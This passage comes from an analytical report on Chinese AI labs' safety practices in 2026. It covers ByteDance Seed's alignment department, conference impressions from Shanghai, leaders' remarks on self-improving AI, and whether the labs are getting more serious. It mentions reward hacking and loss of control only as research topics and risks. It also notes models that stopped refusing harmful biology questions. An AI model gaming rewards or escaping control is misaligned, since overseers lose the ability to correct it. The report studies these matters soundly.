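| | AI data and safety | Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness |
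|---|---|---|
| Reported | August | October |
| Place in the company | Top-level department, alongside Seed | Inside Seed, the AI research unit |
| Leader | Wang Yinglei, formerly in charge of platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok | Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui |
| Origin | A global data team founded in 2023 | The Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team |
| Reported work | Finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data | Alignment, safety testing, monitoring, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |

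The August department is almost no evidence of concern about catastrophe. TechNode describes only data work, and the "safety" in the department's name is presumably *anquan*, which could mean content moderation or data security. Its leader's background at TikTok also suggests one of those meanings. Good data can make a model safer, but every developer needs it anyway.

News of ByteDance's October safety department came from an internal email obtained by The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department's goal in the email was to ensure that advanced models work within safety limits and do only what people have authorised, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The email also promised closer work with outside evaluators.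 Concordia AI's headline of 15 October, two days after The Paper's report, must refer to this department.

An internal email is better evidence than a press release because it is addressed to staff first, but this advantage was brief because Seed published a recruitment post the next day. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed wanted ten researchers, based in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier model teams.

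The promise of computing power is the most important detail in the announcement. Chinese labs are short of advanced chips, so Seed can't use the chips it gives to safety research to improve its next model. If Seed only wanted good publicity, it could have hired the ten researchers and left them to compete for leftover capacity. But it made the promise in a job advertisement, and outsiders will have trouble checking whether the company keeps it.

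DoNews' *字节跳动Seed成立国内首个AI安全与对齐部门* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reported that Seed formed the department partly from the old Responsible AI team. Concordia AI had already counted that team among China's key safety research groups in 2024. Ten new researchers would make a noticeable difference to the team, though not to ByteDance as a whole. By comparison, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it already had at least ten technical staff working on safety.

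In the recruitment post, Seed gave commercial reasons, calling safety and alignment core capabilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. If Seed believes this, its safety researchers should keep their jobs even if safety becomes less politically popular, because the company needs them to sell agents. They might get less support for work on dangers that customers wouldn't notice.

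Yan Lin reports to Wu Yonghui, who leads the people who build the models, so the safety researchers should be able to influence training early. But Wu will also want to launch on time, and if Yan asks for a delay, Wu may be the one who decides. None of the reports mentions Yan having the power to stop a release.

### What visitors heard in Shanghai

The July conference produced the fullest recent accounts of what people in Chinese labs think. Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, concluded that frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Biological, chemical and similar misuse received little attention, and loss of control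 was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions had begun to take more interest in it.

The labs' idea of advanced AI may partly explain this. People in the labs described artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regarded it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects AI to do office work very well has less reason to worry about losing control of it than someone who expects a superintelligence.

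Several people blamed the United States for the limited testing, arguing that its chip controls leave labs short of computing power and therefore more likely to cut corners on safety.

This is plausible for the kinds of safety work that need more computing. Moonshot had to train a second version of its model to learn what removing the hacking data had achieved, and tests in which agents work for hours on a simulated network also use a lot. But a shortage of chips can't explain why Tencent and ByteDance released models that had stopped refusing harmful biology questions, since checking for that takes almost no computing. More chips wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing either, because a lab that sees safety as compliance would probably use them to build a better model.

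Other visitors to China wrote in Lawfare that basically every AI researcher they talked to there complained of a lack of computing power. They took this as proof that the export controls were working and should be tightened. Together, the two accounts are good evidence that Chinese labs lack computing power, but much weaker evidence that having more would improve their safety work.

### How far to trust these conversations

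A visitor to a conference meets the people who attend it, such as executives, public affairs staff and researchers who are used to foreigners. Graylin referred to "several" and "multiple" people but did not say how many worked at each lab or what their jobs were. The engineer who runs a company's biological tests, if it has one, may not have been in Shanghai. An impression formed from a handful of labs can also hide differences between them. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, seem to differ a good deal on safety.

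Company insiders also have to consider what they can safely say. In Shanghai, lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. That same month, the Financial Times and Reuters reported that officials had been discussing closing weights with leading companies. Graylin suggested that the leaders hadn't heard about the discussions, that the government was divided, or that the planned restriction was narrower than the reports implied. The leaders may also have known about the discussions but not wanted to tell an American visitor about a confidential meeting with the commerce ministry.

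The people Graylin met most often asked for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and they also hoped for access to advanced chip-making in Taiwan. Blaming American controls for poor safety testing supports those requests. Their admission that labs treat safety as compliance is probably the most reliable thing Graylin heard, because it makes the labs look bad and doesn't help their case.

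Even that admission may not cover everything a lab does, since an executive may not know about a small team's work or may not consider it a priority. If Z.ai's account of its internal monitoring is right, someone there considered loss of control a priority by July 2026.

Anonymous surveys would avoid some of these problems, but nobody appears to have published one of employees at the nine companies. Chinese staff also have not protested publicly as some American staff have. Thorbecke noted that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure from employees who are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Chinese employees may be less worried, or they may risk more by speaking out.

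### What company leaders say about self-improving AI

Leaders' public statements are easier for outsiders to attribute than private conversations, but it is harder to tell whether the speaker meant them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, recently said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "all the world".

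Tang addressed one of the risks that most concern Western researchers, which most Chinese executives have not done. But he asked for cooperation between countries and didn't say what Z.ai, which wants its next model to train itself, would do without it. Calling for international cooperation is also politically safe in China. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, similarly called AI safety "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone".

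A statement that limits the speaker's own company would be more convincing. Moonshot's rule about the frontier of cyber capability does this to some extent, because outsiders could one day show that the company had broken it, whereas they could never disprove Tang's remark that way.

### Whether the companies are "getting more serious"

On 1 December Thorbecke wrote that leading Chinese companies had shown "in recent weeks" that they were getting more serious about safety. Thorbecke cited precautions at five companies: the three release decisions at Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's commissioned assessment. This account sounds very different from the Asia Society's in July, which described labs doing what the rules required.

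Practice changed between the two accounts. Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's data removal, Tencent's card and DeepSeek's assessment all came after the conference, as did ByteDance's alignment department, which is not on Thorbecke's list. No binding rule required any of them. Graylin, writing in July, could not have seen this evidence and might have written a more hopeful account in December.

But the two observers also relied on different evidence, since Thorbecke judged companies by what they had released and published, while Graylin asked people about their priorities. A lab can take a costly precaution because its managers fear sanctions or a new law, and its staff would still describe safety as compliance if a visitor asked. Thorbecke acknowledged that pressure was coming from abroad and increasingly from Chinese officials, but thought the recent trend would probably not be enough.

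Observers at the same event could disagree. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society accounts, came back from Shanghai impressed by a "major evolution in thinking" about safety. He had focused on research and standards bodies, especially Shanghai AI Lab, where he thought people now treated safety as an engineering problem and not mainly as content moderation. But he saw little public evidence that the lab could legally demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Zhipu before their release. The progress he saw may therefore have changed little at the companies Graylin described.

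The new precautions also fit one part of the July account. Graylin had expected Chinese interest in cooperation to be greater on cyber, biological and chemical misuse than on loss of control, and Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data removal both concerned cyberattacks. Such misuse has identifiable victims, who may include Chinese companies and ministries, and the government was already drafting rules on it.

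Some of the added precautions may reflect more capable models rather than growing concern about risk. Z.ai had less reason to delay GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, than a successor that scored 54.4. A company whose attitude to risk had not changed since 2024 might have released everything promptly until 2026 and then started to hold models back because they had become more dangerous.

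Loss of control offers a cleaner comparison, because Graylin found in July that it was largely missing from the labs' priorities, and customers and regulators put less pressure on companies to address it. The new evidence on it is thinner. DeepSeek paid for an assessment that covered loss of control and worked on reward hacking, while ByteDance created a department whose new researchers had yet to show any results.
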